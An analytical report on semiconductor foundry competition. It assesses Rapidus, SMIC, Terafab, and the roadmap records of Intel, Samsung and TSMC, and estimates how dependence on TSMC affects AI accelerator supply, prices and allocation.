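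Rapidus also needs customers. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) counted 60 potential customers in July, but none had committed to buying in volume. To attract them, Rapidus plans to charge about $20,000 a wafer, according to *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026). If TSMC charges $30,000 a wafer and 70 percent of its phone-sized chips work, Rapidus could match TSMC's cost to customers per working chip with a yield of about 47 percent.

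The low price raises the number of wafers a fab must sell to break even. At $20,000 a wafer, the hypothetical $25 billion fab described earlier would have to sell about 32,000 a month, or 64 percent of its capacity. If the Japanese government's $15 billion paid for part of the fab, the break-even volume would fall to about 13,000 wafers a month. That is still more than the minimum in Tesla's contract with Samsung would buy, and some of the public money has to pay for research instead of the fab.

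Rapidus is aiming at smaller customers. Many fabs process wafers in batches for some steps, while Rapidus processes every wafer one at a time, which gives its engineers data sooner and lets it deliver small orders quickly. This could make Rapidus useful to companies whose orders TSMC gives low priority, but it wouldn't give Nvidia or Google a second source for their accelerators.

### How SMIC makes chips without EUV

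ASML has never been allowed to sell EUV machines in China, so SMIC prints its smallest features with older machines that use 193-nanometer light. The shortest distance between neighboring lines that a machine can print in one exposure is, in theory:

minimum pitch = wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)

The numerical aperture describes how wide a range of angles the lens collects. It is 1.35 for the best 193-nanometer machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer, and 0.33 for standard EUV machines. The smallest spacing that one exposure can print is therefore about 71 nanometers for the 193-nanometer machines and 20 nanometers for EUV. The tightest wires on a 7-nanometer-class chip are about 40 nanometers apart, so an EUV machine can print them in one exposure, while a 193-nanometer machine needs more than one.

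Multi-patterning lets a fab print finer patterns than a single exposure allows. A fab can split a dense pattern into two or more sparse ones and print them in turn, each shifted by a few tens of nanometers. It can also print widely spaced lines, coat their sides with another material and remove the original lines, which leaves two thin lines for every one it printed. Both methods add masks, etching and cleaning, and a misalignment of a few nanometers can ruin the chip.

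Replacing each EUV exposure with several on older machines raises cost and lowers yield. Suppose a process needs 60 exposures, 12 of them with EUV, and each exposure adds 0.005 defects per square centimeter, for a total of 0.30. If three exposures on older machines replace each EUV exposure, the process needs 84 exposures and the total rises to 0.42.

| | With EUV | Without EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per wafer | 60 | 84 |
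| Defects per cm² | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Yield of a 1 cm² chip | 74% | 66% |
| Yield of an 8 cm² chip without spare circuits | 9% | 3.5% |

If every exposure takes the same machine time, the fab without EUV also makes 29 percent fewer wafers. It produces about 63 percent as many working phone chips and 27 percent as many defect-free large dies as a fab with EUV. Spare circuits would reduce the loss for AI chips, as they do at Samsung and Intel. The loss grows at each new node because finer lines need more steps.

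### SMIC's node and output

SMIC's newest known process is N+3, which it uses for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes N+3 as 7-nanometer class. A teardown showed that SMIC had packed transistors more densely than before but that the chip was still much less efficient than foreign rivals. TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometers in 2018. SMIC is therefore not a leading-edge producer, though it can make AI accelerators that Chinese companies want.

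SMIC can't make enough chips even for its Chinese customers. This shortage limits China's effort to replace Nvidia more immediately than any lack of design skill, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometer-class capacity in 2026, but SMIC doesn't publish how many of these wafers it makes, so it's unclear how large the increase would be.

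SMIC's revenue from all its processes was $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). TSMC's revenue from N2 alone was higher in the same quarter.

Huawei nevertheless expects its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, and plans yearly upgrades through 2029, Ma (2026) reported in *China's chip push gains momentum*. The faster schedule helps only if Huawei can get enough wafers, and 14 other chipmakers are competing for the same capacity.

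### Chinese lithography machines

China's effort to build its own lithography machines has two parts, one of which is to replace the 193-nanometer machines it buys from ASML. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing such a machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai startup. Success would protect SMIC's existing processes from tighter export rules but would not change the cost of multi-patterning.

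The other is EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype machine early that year, which generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML delivered its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, and chipmakers first used the technology in volume around 2019. China may need less than 13 years because it can learn from ASML's work and hire people who did it. Even so, a machine that prints its first chips in 2028 or 2030 would still be some way from running continuously in a fab.

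Yu (2026) argues in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* that China may not need to catch up in lithography before it catches up in advanced chips. Some companies are trying to avoid EUV. Jiang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* that one Shanghai startup has opened a pilot line for transistors made from sheets only a few atoms thick and hopes to match 5-nanometer chips by 2029. TSMC introduced its 5-nanometer process in 2020, so the startup would still be nine years behind if it succeeded. The pilot line also uses 200-millimeter wafers, which have less than half the area of standard 300-millimeter wafers.

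### Why a Chinese supplier would split the market

If SMIC made a breakthrough, TSMC would not be the *sole producer* of leading-edge chips, but this would do little for customers in the United States or South Korea. Chinese customers provided 90.8 percent of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and SMIC said it had shifted capacity toward them because their demand was growing faster.

Foreign companies have good reasons to avoid SMIC. Its 7-nanometer-class chips would use more electricity than ones from TSMC, and new American sanctions could cut off the supply. From December 2027, a U.S. law will also bar federal agencies from buying many products that contain SMIC's chips, so a cloud company that sells to the government could hardly build its data centers around them.

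The market would probably split in two, with Chinese companies depending on SMIC and any other fabs China builds, and everyone else depending on TSMC and any surviving rivals. TSMC could then be the *sole foundry supplier* for most of the world's customers even if China had a large supplier of its own.

### Terafab

SpaceX and Tesla plan to build Terafab in Grimes County, Texas. According to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克拟与台积电重谈Terafab合作 晶圆厂运营权成谈判焦点* (2026), the site would make, package and test logic and memory chips, with more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space. The chips would go into Tesla's robots and driverless taxis and into data centers that SpaceX wants to put in orbit.

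SpaceX says the two companies will need chips for more than 1 terawatt of computing. One terawatt would power a billion accelerators at 1,000 watts each. A wafer holds about 65 dies of the largest size, so even if every die worked, the chips would take about 15 million wafers, or 25 years of Samsung's planned output at Taylor. The first phase's budget of about $16.8 billion is two-thirds of the price of the hypothetical $25 billion logic fab, and must also cover memory and packaging.

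Tesla began building a research fab for Terafab in April 2026. Musk hopes for a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, a schedule he calls very aggressive. He is allowing about two and a half years, whereas TSMC took about three and a half, from April 2021 to late 2024, to bring its first Arizona fab from groundbreaking to volume production with a process it already ran in Taiwan. Terafab also has to obtain lithography machines while TSMC, Samsung and Intel are buying more.

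Terafab's technology is undecided. Intel has announced its participation, but the companies have not made clear whether Terafab would use an Intel process such as 14A. TSMC is another possibility. Musk confirmed in early October that he was talking to TSMC, then said that Tesla and SpaceX would build and run Terafab themselves and that TSMC could at most rent part of it.

TSMC first acknowledged the talks on October 15, according to *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026). Wei said TSMC was exploring whether it could use Terafab's capacity. 张 reported that Wei was open to different arrangements but insisted that TSMC would have to operate the fab.

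In early November the trade publication DigiTimes reported, citing suppliers, that Musk was reconsidering and might let TSMC build and run the plant. *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (Seyfferth, 2026) relates the idea to TSMC's fab in Dresden, Germany, which TSMC operates and 70 percent of which it owns. Three of its customers own 10 percent each. Neither side has announced such a deal for Terafab.

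Terafab's effect on TSMC's position depends more on who runs it than on whether it opens. If TSMC operates it, customers will have more capacity but no new supplier. If Musk's companies run it with an Intel process, Intel's technology will gain a large user. In either case, Terafab would mostly serve its owners, so it would not by itself prevent TSMC from becoming the sole foundry supplier. It could even weaken Samsung, because Tesla would have less reason to place new orders there once it had its own fab.

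### Can a newcomer take a shorter path?

TSMC's estimate of five to seven years should be too pessimistic for some newcomers, because they don't have to invent a process or search for buyers. The best precedent is GlobalFoundries, which licensed Samsung's 14-nanometer process in April 2014. By mid-2016, about two years later, AMD was selling graphics chips made with it.

But GlobalFoundries had advantages that Rapidus and Terafab lack. It already ran large fabs with experienced staff, and Samsung was about to start volume production on the same process. The license also helped GlobalFoundries with only one node, its last before leaving the leading edge.

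Rapidus's experience suggests that a license saves much less time when nobody has mass-produced the process. Rapidus was founded in 2022 and plans to start volume production in the winter of 2027–28, more than five years later. Its AI chips will take at least six years from its founding, or about eight if customers wait for the finished design kit. That is no faster than TSMC's estimate, even though IBM had already done much of the research.

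Guaranteed demand also helps, because it gives engineers many wafers to learn from while yields are still poor. SMIC benefits most, because Chinese AI companies have few other suppliers and will accept expensive chips. Musk could likewise order his companies to use Terafab's early output. But Tesla can also buy from Samsung and TSMC, so using Terafab's low-yield wafers would cost it more than buying elsewhere.

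TSMC's estimate, counted from the start of the research fab in April 2026, would put Terafab's volume production between 2031 and 2033. Terafab could reach that stage in about 2029 or 2030 if it used a process that Intel or TSMC already runs, but it would then depend on that company. Rapidus could sell standard 2-nanometer chips in modest numbers before 2030 if it solves its memory problem soon. It would still need a second node to become a lasting supplier, and would have to pay for that node before the first had earned much money.

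## Past promises and current forecasts

Whether Samsung and Intel become lasting alternatives to TSMC depends heavily on nodes planned for 2028 and 2029. In the past, TSMC has usually begun volume production on schedule. Intel's newest process reached buyers about a year late. Samsung has started some nodes on time but struggled to turn them into widely sold chips.

### Ready, on sale, or available to others

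A company can claim to have met a target date at several stages. It may declare a process ready for production long before a product made on it goes on sale. Volume production for outside customers can come years later or never.

*Intel's Process Roadmap to 2025* (Cutress, July 2021) noted that Intel described some nodes as "ready" and others as "ramping", and was less open about product dates. Even the meaning of "volume production" varies. Tom's Hardware's *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* points out that TSMC typically starts a node in December and describes this as a second-half start, so most of the output comes the following year. Intel usually starts in its development fab in Oregon, where it makes relatively few wafers.

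### The record

Intel's promises in the table come from the roadmap that Intel (2021) published when Pat Gelsinger was chief executive. The others come from Samsung's and TSMC's announcements.

| Company | Promise | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Intel 7 products in 2021 | 2021 | PC chips on sale November 2021 |
| Intel | Intel 4 ready in late 2022, products in 2023 | 2021 | Declared ready late 2022; laptop chips on sale December 2023 |
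| Intel | Intel 3 ready in second half of 2023 | 2021 | Declared ready late 2023; server chips on sale June 2024 |
| Intel | 20A ramp in 2024 | 2021 | Canceled September 2024 |
| Intel | 18A in early 2025 | 2021 | Volume late 2025; laptop chips on sale January 2026 |
| Samsung | World leader in logic chips, including foundry, by 2030 | 2019 | Foundry share fell from about 19% in early 2019 to 6.8% in late 2025 |
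| Samsung | 3 nm production in first half of 2022 | 2021 | Started June 30, 2022; phone processor in 2025 |
| Samsung | 2 nm production in 2025 | 2021 | Started late 2025; in phones early 2026 |
| Samsung | Taylor fab running in second half of 2024 | 2021 | Trial production planned for end of 2026 |
| Samsung | 1.4 nm production in 2027 | 2022 | Now planned for 2029 |
| TSMC | N3 volume in second half of 2022 | 2020 | Started December 2022; in iPhones September 2023 |
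| TSMC | N2 volume in 2025 | 2022 | Started late 2025; in iPhones September 2026 |
| TSMC | Second Arizona fab running in 2026 | 2022 | Now planned for third quarter of 2027 |

Intel called its plan "five nodes in four years", and observers disagree about whether it succeeded. RCR Wireless News' *Checking in on the Intel five nodes in four years plan* concluded "seemingly, yes", accepting 20A as a bridge to 18A. PC Gamer's *Intel plots 1nm silicon for 2027* counted far fewer than five, partly because Intel 7 was arguably an improved and renamed existing process. A strict count that also treats Intel 3 as a refinement of Intel 4 and leaves out 20A gives two new nodes, Intel 4 and 18A.

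That is still a large achievement after Intel's long delays at 10 nanometers. But Intel changed the plan in ways the dates alone don't show. According to Cutress, 18A was supposed to use High-NA lithography, which Intel has since put off until 14A. When Intel dropped 20A, Sell presented the decision as a benefit of 18A's early success.

Gelsinger also promised "process performance parity in 2024 and leadership by 2025", according to Futurum Group's *Intel Provides its Multi-Year Roadmap Beyond 3nm to 20A*. Intel missed parity, since in 2024 it was buying the main parts of its new PC processors from TSMC. Leadership is harder to judge because Intel defined it as performance per watt. 18A may be the fastest process in its class, but laptop tests don't show that it is the most efficient.

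Intel has fallen furthest short of its foundry promises. In 2021 it announced Amazon's cloud business as a packaging customer and said it was excited about working with Qualcomm on 20A, a node it later canceled. In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers paid the foundry $293 million, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). That was about 5 percent of the foundry's revenue.

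The start date of a new chip process can be a poor guide to when its chips will reach products. Samsung launched its 3-nanometer process on the last possible day to meet its deadline, but took three more years to put a 3-nanometer processor in a phone. It was much faster at 2 nanometers, where a phone processor followed within months.

TSMC's dates are more useful because Apple, a demanding customer, depends on them. Both N3 and N2 reached iPhones about nine months after volume production began, in time for Apple's usual September launch. TSMC protected the N2 date partly by moving backside power to a later process. Its record abroad is weaker. In October 2026, 张 reported that the second Arizona fab was ahead of schedule, but that schedule had been revised, and the fab is running behind the original 2026 date.

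### When will 14A arrive?

In July 2026, Intel forecast trial production of 14A in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production in 2028. The 2027 date is for Intel's own products. Tom's Hardware notes that the first products would appear in 2029 if volume production began in November or December 2028. Intel's February 2024 roadmap had placed 14A in 2026, so the date has slipped by about two years.

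Luke Lin, an analyst at the research arm of the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, gives a much later date. Chang (2026), in *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030*, reported Lin's view on July 10, thirteen days before Intel announced its commitment to 2028. Lin examined how fast the three companies were adding capacity and argued that market expectations were too optimistic in several areas.

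The two forecasts may be less contradictory than they look. Intel could start making its own 14A processors in late 2028 and still have little capacity for other companies until after 2030. On 18A, volume production for other companies will probably start at least two years after volume production of Intel's own chips. The same gap on 14A would put volume production for other companies in late 2030, even if Intel met its current date.

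A shorter gap is plausible for 14A because customers have more time to prepare. Intel released the finished 18A design kit in July 2024, little more than a year before volume production. It released the nearly final 14A kit in October 2026, about two years before the planned ramp.

Samsung's commercial goal for 2028 is a turnaround in its foundry business. South Korean industry sources cited in *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year* (Tsai, 2026) said this depended on stable operations at Taylor and on large orders. Taylor is already more than two years behind its original schedule. Orders for older nodes could also produce a turnaround, but they would not make Samsung a leading-edge alternative.

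### Shares at 2 nanometers

Lin expected TSMC's lead at 2 nanometers to widen. He expected Samsung to fill its 4-nanometer lines instead, making the logic die that each stack of HBM4, the latest high-bandwidth memory, needs at its base.

TSMC earned about $3.7 billion from N2 in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 41,000 wafers a month at $30,000 each. The next table uses figures given earlier to make rough estimates of Samsung's share of 2-nanometer wafers made for outside customers in 2028, under different assumptions. It leaves out Intel and Rapidus, which will probably supply very few by then.

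| TSMC's monthly N2 output in 2028 | Samsung makes only Tesla's minimum, about 10,000 wafers | Samsung fills Taylor with 50,000 outside wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the 2026 rate: 82,000 | 11% | 38% |
| Four times the 2026 rate: 164,000 | 6% | 23% |

TSMC plans to more than double its annual N2 capacity in 2027, so the lower row is more plausible. To fill Taylor by 2028, Samsung would have to win several large customers very soon. A share around 10 percent therefore seems more likely than one above 20 percent. A 10 percent share would matter to a few large customers but wouldn't replace much of TSMC's output.

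Reported market shares depend on how a company defines the market, and a company worried about antitrust investigations has good reason to prefer a definition that makes its share smaller. In July 2024 TSMC began using a broader definition that included packaging, testing, mask-making and most companies that manufacture their own chips. That definition put its 2023 share at 28 percent, compared with about 60 percent on the usual one.

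### TSMC's view of its competitors

In July 2026 Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked TSMC how it would respond to Samsung's memory profits, American support for Intel, and customers' talks with both companies. Wei replied that money and government help were welcome, but that companies won business through technology, manufacturing and customer trust. He said this had not changed in his career of more than 30 years.

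Chan had also asked whether competitors might reserve more of ASML's EUV machines, since ASML had just announced an expansion for 2028. Wei's answer didn't address this. Earlier in the call, TSMC had said it expected no bottlenecks in its own expansion because it worked with equipment suppliers well in advance.

Wei had been more complimentary in April, when he called Intel a formidable competitor (Mujtaba, *TSMC’s CEO Calls Intel a Formidable Competitor*). By October the tone had hardened, and *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reported that supply-chain sources heard an increasingly explicit assertion of bargaining power.

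TSMC benefits both from praising Intel, which makes the market look competitive to regulators, and from warning about shortcuts, which discourages customers from leaving. Its spending is better evidence of what it believes than these statements are. Its larger 2026 budget and extra 3-nanometer fabs suggest that it takes the risk of losing customers seriously.

### Who gains from a forecast

Companies have an interest in sounding confident. Intel announced its 14A commitment in July and sold $23 billion of shares in August. Securities law limits outright falsehood, but companies protect themselves by warning that their forward-looking statements may prove wrong. Their near-term promises deserve more trust because investors can soon check them. In July, for example, Intel promised version 0.9 of the 14A design kit for October, and Blackwood confirms that it arrived.

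Intel expects its 2027 capital spending to be significantly above the 2026 level, as a serious 14A ramp would require. On December 4, Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* that some customers were considering buying Intel shares or paying in advance to secure capacity. A large prepayment would be much better evidence of future volume than a roadmap, but so far the claim comes only from Intel, and the customers have not yet decided.

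Brokers have different incentives. Their clients trade on changes in expectations, and their banks can earn fees from share sales, so their optimism often rises with the share price. KeyBanc's reported yield for 18A circulated shortly after Intel's shares had peaked, and it was well above the figure Intel's chief executive gave four months later. This is a reason not to treat a broker's number as a measurement, though it doesn't prove that the share price influenced KeyBanc.

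Trade publications often rely on unnamed suppliers, who may know about equipment orders but seldom see yields or contracts. Their reports can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. TechPowerUp relayed the Korean report that gave the 10 percent yield figure for 18A and called the process unfit for mass production, about a year before Intel began producing it in volume. Lin's forecast for 14A draws on a report from an American brokerage, so an investor who reads both is getting the same evidence twice.

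Intel has also been too pessimistic about its own future. It canceled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*).

### How much to discount the dates

Past forecasts suggest allowing for different delays at different milestones. TSMC's date for volume production is usually reliable, but it is sensible to allow about nine more months for products. For Intel, it is sensible to add up to a year to the date for its own products and at least two years to the date for volume production for outside customers. Samsung promised 2-nanometer production in 2025, and Tesla expects volume production in mid-2027, which also suggests a gap of about two years.

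| Process | Announced volume production | First major products, adjusted | Outside volume, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Intel 14A | 2028 | 2029 | 2030–2031 |
| Samsung 1.4 nm | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |

These adjustments are based on only a few nodes and don't account for the possibility that a company cancels its plans. Intel canceled one of the five nodes on its 2021 roadmap, and Samsung has already delayed its 1.4-nanometer process by two years. Tan may also make more cautious promises than Gelsinger did, which would make the discount for Intel too large.

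Even on these estimates, neither Intel nor Samsung would have produced chips in volume for outside customers on two successive nodes before about 2030 or 2031. TSMC plans volume production of A13 and A12, both improved versions of A14, from 2029, so customers would be comparing Intel's and Samsung's new processes with these.

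## What a single supplier would mean for the supply of AI chips

TSMC makes the main compute dies for almost all AI accelerators sold outside China, so AI companies already face many of the effects of a single supplier. They are exposed to disruption in Taiwan, a failed manufacturing process, TSMC's decisions on price and allocation, and political pressure on the company. A second foundry would reduce some of these risks, but it would have done little to raise accelerator output in 2024 and 2025, when packaging and memory were the main constraints.

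### How much computing power depends on TSMC

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that draws on company reports and analysts' estimates, measures accelerators in "H100-equivalents", based on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations relative to that of Nvidia's H100. Its figures for January to September 2025, the last three quarters with complete data, add up to 9.7 million H100-equivalents.

| Designer | Maker of the main compute die | Share of computing power sold, January–September 2025 |
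|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | TSMC, 4 nm; Rubin on 3 nm | 62% |
| Google | TSMC, 5 nm and 3 nm | 19% |
| Amazon | TSMC, 5 nm for Trainium2 | 10% |
| AMD | TSMC, 3 nm for the MI350 | 5% |
| Huawei | SMIC and, for many 2025 chips, TSMC | 4% |
| Microsoft | TSMC, 3 nm for Maia 200 | Not tracked |
| Meta | TSMC | Not tracked |

The four American designers in the data account for 96 percent of the total. Most of Epoch AI's estimates have ranges spanning about a factor of two, and it is least confident about Amazon. But errors in the split among the four hardly affect TSMC's share, because TSMC supplies them all.

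Part of Huawei's 4 percent also came from TSMC. Epoch AI reports that a teardown found TSMC-made logic dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator in 2025. It assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

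Microsoft and Meta are not in the data, but they also use TSMC. According to Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026), the company's newest accelerator is made on TSMC's 3-nanometer process. The evidence for Meta's MTIA chips is second-hand. IBS Electronics' *Meta Expands In-House AI Chip Roadmap With Broadcom* (2026) cites reports by Reuters and Wired that TSMC manufactures them. Designing its own accelerator therefore reduces a cloud company's dependence on Nvidia but not on TSMC.

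### What losing one place would cost

The share of new AI chips lost if one place stops producing depends on the main supplier's share of the market and the share of its capacity in that place. Suppose 90 percent of new accelerators come from one company and 80 percent of its relevant capacity is in Taiwan. If Taiwan stops producing, the world loses 0.90 × 0.80, or 72 percent, of new supply. The table varies each share in turn, assuming that all other suppliers are outside Taiwan and keep working.

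| Case | First supplier's share | Part of its capacity in Taiwan | New supply lost if Taiwan stops | New supply that depends on the first supplier's process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| A second supplier has 20% of the market | 80% | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| The first supplier moves fabs abroad | 90% | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| Both changes | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |

A second supplier with a fifth of the market reduces the loss by only 8 percentage points. The first supplier could achieve the same by moving about 9 percent of its capacity out of Taiwan. Still, that reduction raises the surviving supply from 28 to 36 percent of normal, an increase of more than a quarter. Unlike moving fabs, a second supplier also offers some protection if the first supplier's process fails.

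As of late 2026, TSMC makes all its 3- and 2-nanometer chips in Taiwan, and will do so until its second Arizona fab starts volume production in 2027. Losing Taiwan would remove nearly all new supply outside China of accelerators built on those nodes. The first Arizona fab could still supply some chips made on TSMC's 4-nanometer process, such as Nvidia's Blackwell. Samsung and Intel have leading-edge fabs outside Taiwan, but neither uses them to make a major accelerator.

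A rough estimate suggests that 80 percent could be about right for Taiwan's share of TSMC's leading-edge capacity at the end of 2028. Epoch AI puts world output of 3- to 5-nanometer wafers at 3.2 million to 3.5 million for the year to August 2025, and TSMC's share of such capacity at about 90 percent. That is about 250,000 wafers a month for TSMC, including those from its first Arizona fab. TSMC also plans to open four 3-nanometer fabs by the end of 2028. It described three of them in July 2026, one each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and had already planned the fourth, in Tainan. If the first Arizona fab and the four new ones each make 30,000 wafers a month, the total will rise to 370,000, and the three fabs abroad will make 24 percent of it. Adding 164,000 2-nanometer wafers a month, the higher of the earlier estimates for 2028, would reduce the foreign share to 17 percent, since TSMC would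 still make those wafers in Taiwan. TSMC doesn't publish the size of these fabs, so the true share could differ by several points.

### Earthquakes, blockades and war

The length of a stoppage matters as much as its size. A strong earthquake or a power failure might stop fabs for days. A week without production is about 2 percent of a year's output, and if the event also ruined a month's worth of unfinished wafers, the loss would be nearly 10 percent. TSMC could normally make up some of this by raising production afterward. But with demand far above supply, its leading-edge fabs have little spare capacity, so much of the lost output would not be recovered.

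A blockade of Taiwan could stop the fabs without damaging them, because they need regular deliveries of chemicals and spare parts. It could also prevent finished chips from being shipped out. If a war destroyed the fabs, replacing them would take years. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years, even with support from engineers in Taiwan.

Accelerator shipments would continue for a while after production stopped. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished accelerator ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. If only the logic fabs stopped, dies already on their way to packaging could keep shipments going for nearly four months. If packaging stopped at the same time, as it would in a blockade, shipments would end after about two months.

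Inventories would help some designers more than others. Nvidia and AMD hold finished chips and parts in anticipation of orders, while Epoch AI notes that Google and Amazon don't hold finished chips themselves. However, a blockade would trap any unfinished chips still in Taiwan.

### Installed chips would keep running

Accelerators already in data centers don't need new wafers, so losing TSMC's factories would slow the growth of computing power long before it reduced the total amount. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth is steady, installed capacity also grows 2.5-fold a year, and chips less than a year old make up 60 percent of that capacity.

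The next table starts with an installed capacity of 100 and applies the losses from the earlier example. It excludes retirements and assumes that the surviving suppliers would have kept growing at the same rate.

| New supply lost | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 250 | 625 |
| 45% | 100 | 183 | 389 |
| 64% | 100 | 154 | 289 |
| 72% | 100 | 142 | 247 |
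| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If 72 percent of new supply were lost, the world's computing power would still grow by 42 percent in a year. After two years it would reach about the level previously expected after one. Even if production stopped entirely, the stock would shrink slowly at first, because few of the chips are old. If every chip lasted exactly five years, the total would fall by about 2 percent in the first year, 15 percent within three years and 39 percent within four.

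Slower growth would still be a serious problem for AI companies, which sign customers and plan training runs on the assumption that capacity will keep multiplying. Without new chips, a company that wanted to train a larger model would have to take computing power away from its paying users or outbid another company for existing machines. Companies with the most installed chips would gain an advantage over newcomers, regardless of the quality of their models.

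### A failed process

A technical failure at a sole supplier would affect all customers at once, wherever its fabs were. The best precedent is Intel, which led the industry in manufacturing before its long delays at 10 nanometers. AMD had by then moved its future processors to TSMC, so buyers of PCs and servers could choose AMD's chips instead. If Intel had been the only leading-edge manufacturer, they would all have had to wait.

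Accelerator designers have no such alternative at the leading edge. Most converged on TSMC's 3-nanometer process in 2026, and Nvidia plans to move to A16 for Feynman, the generation Epoch AI expects in 2028. A16 will be TSMC's first process with backside power. If A16 had problems, Nvidia could redesign Feynman for a process that already worked, but it would lose time and some of the gain expected from A16.

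A delay to a new node would slow efficiency gains but not stop production, because the older nodes would still work. TSMC expects A14 chips to use 25 to 30 percent less power than N2 chips at the same speed, so a data center with a fixed supply of electricity could run 33 to 43 percent more of them. If A14 arrived two years late, the industry would go without that gain for two years, though better designs and packaging could make up part of it.

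TSMC reduces this risk by changing one thing at a time, as it did when it left backside power out of N2. Its yields on A14 test memory are also encouraging. A major failure therefore seems unlikely at any one node, but the risk grows over several. If each node had a 5 percent chance of a serious delay, the chance of at least one serious delay across four nodes would be about 19 percent.

### Prices

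On TSMC's July 2026 call, an analyst asked about wafer prices now that memory makers were earning more. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, replied that the company did not want to squeeze its customers out of the market and would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold. He said he wanted a margin high enough to pay for expansion. TSMC still charges more for each new node.

Accelerator makers could absorb a much larger increase in wafer prices than phone makers could. A wafer holds about 65 dies of the largest size. If it cost $20,000 and 70 percent of the dies were good enough to sell, each sellable die would cost about $440. Nvidia's B300 uses two such dies and sells for roughly $40,000, so the logic would account for about $880, or 2 percent of the price. Doubling the wafer price would add another 2 percent, and quintupling it would add about $3,500, or 9 percent.

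For a phone processor that costs $67 on N2, a fivefold price rise would add $268, enough to make many phones unsellable. As long as TSMC charges all its customers similar prices, the risk of losing phone orders therefore helps protect accelerator designers from such a rise. A foundry with no rivals could more easily charge AI companies a separate, higher price. Much of the increase would come out of Nvidia's profits, and the number of accelerators sold might change very little.

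Wei's restraint is also weak evidence of what TSMC would do without competitors. He spoke while Samsung and Intel were courting TSMC's customers, and customers who feel exploited have a reason to help a rival improve. If both companies left the market, TSMC would only have to consider how much its customers could pay.

### Who gets the wafers

In a shortage, allocation matters more to AI companies than price. TSMC doesn't publish its rules for allocating wafers, but Wei has described parts of the process. In July he said TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of ordinary processors, graphics processors and other accelerators. TSMC also checks data-center sites, which is a sensible precaution but makes it a judge of its customers' business plans. A startup without a data center could find it hard to qualify for wafers.

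The shortage is large. One analyst on the same call said he and his colleagues assumed that demand at 3 nanometers and below was 30 to 50 percent above TSMC's supply, which would leave 23 to 33 percent of demand unmet. He asked whether the gap was even larger. Wei would not give a number but called it "very big".

The technology newsletter Stratechery, as relayed by Wccftech, argues that TSMC's caution about new fabs shifts risk to its customers, because cloud companies lose revenue if TSMC builds too little. TSMC has less to lose than they do, since a wafer it sells for $20,000 can carry enough dies for 22 accelerators, together worth about $900,000. If a competitor had spare capacity, TSMC would lose more by leaving orders unfilled. TSMC substantially increased its budget and its 3-nanometer plans in 2026, so competition or pressure from customers is already having some effect.

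AI companies have so far had room to increase their share of leading-edge wafers, because most of these wafers go into other products. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used only about 12 percent of 3- to 5-nanometer wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they doubled that share by outbidding phone and PC makers, other customers would lose about 14 percent of their wafers. That room is shrinking as AI accelerators move to 3 nanometers. Nvidia alone could take more than half of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2027.

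### Political pressure

A single supplier also gives governments one company to pressure. Taiwan can refuse to let TSMC use its newest processes abroad, and the United States can change the tariff exemptions that depend on TSMC's American fabs. North American customers provided 79 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张, so TSMC can hardly ignore the US government. The Commerce Department's blunt approach to Intel in 2025 and the reported White House pressure on Apple suggest that American officials are willing to pressure individual companies.

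AI companies outside the United States face the danger that TSMC might have to serve American customers first in a shortage. A second supplier would help them only if it were less exposed to pressure from the U.S. government. Samsung is based in South Korea, though its newest foundry plant is in Texas. Intel would offer little protection, since the U.S. government is one of its largest shareholders.

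### Why a second foundry couldn't step in quickly

If TSMC's fabs stopped, its customers would have to adapt their designs before Samsung or Intel could make them. Tesla will have needed one to two years to add Samsung as a maker of its AI5 chip, in normal conditions and with engineers who already knew the foundry. In an emergency, many chip designers would need the same engineers, licensed circuit blocks and test runs at once.

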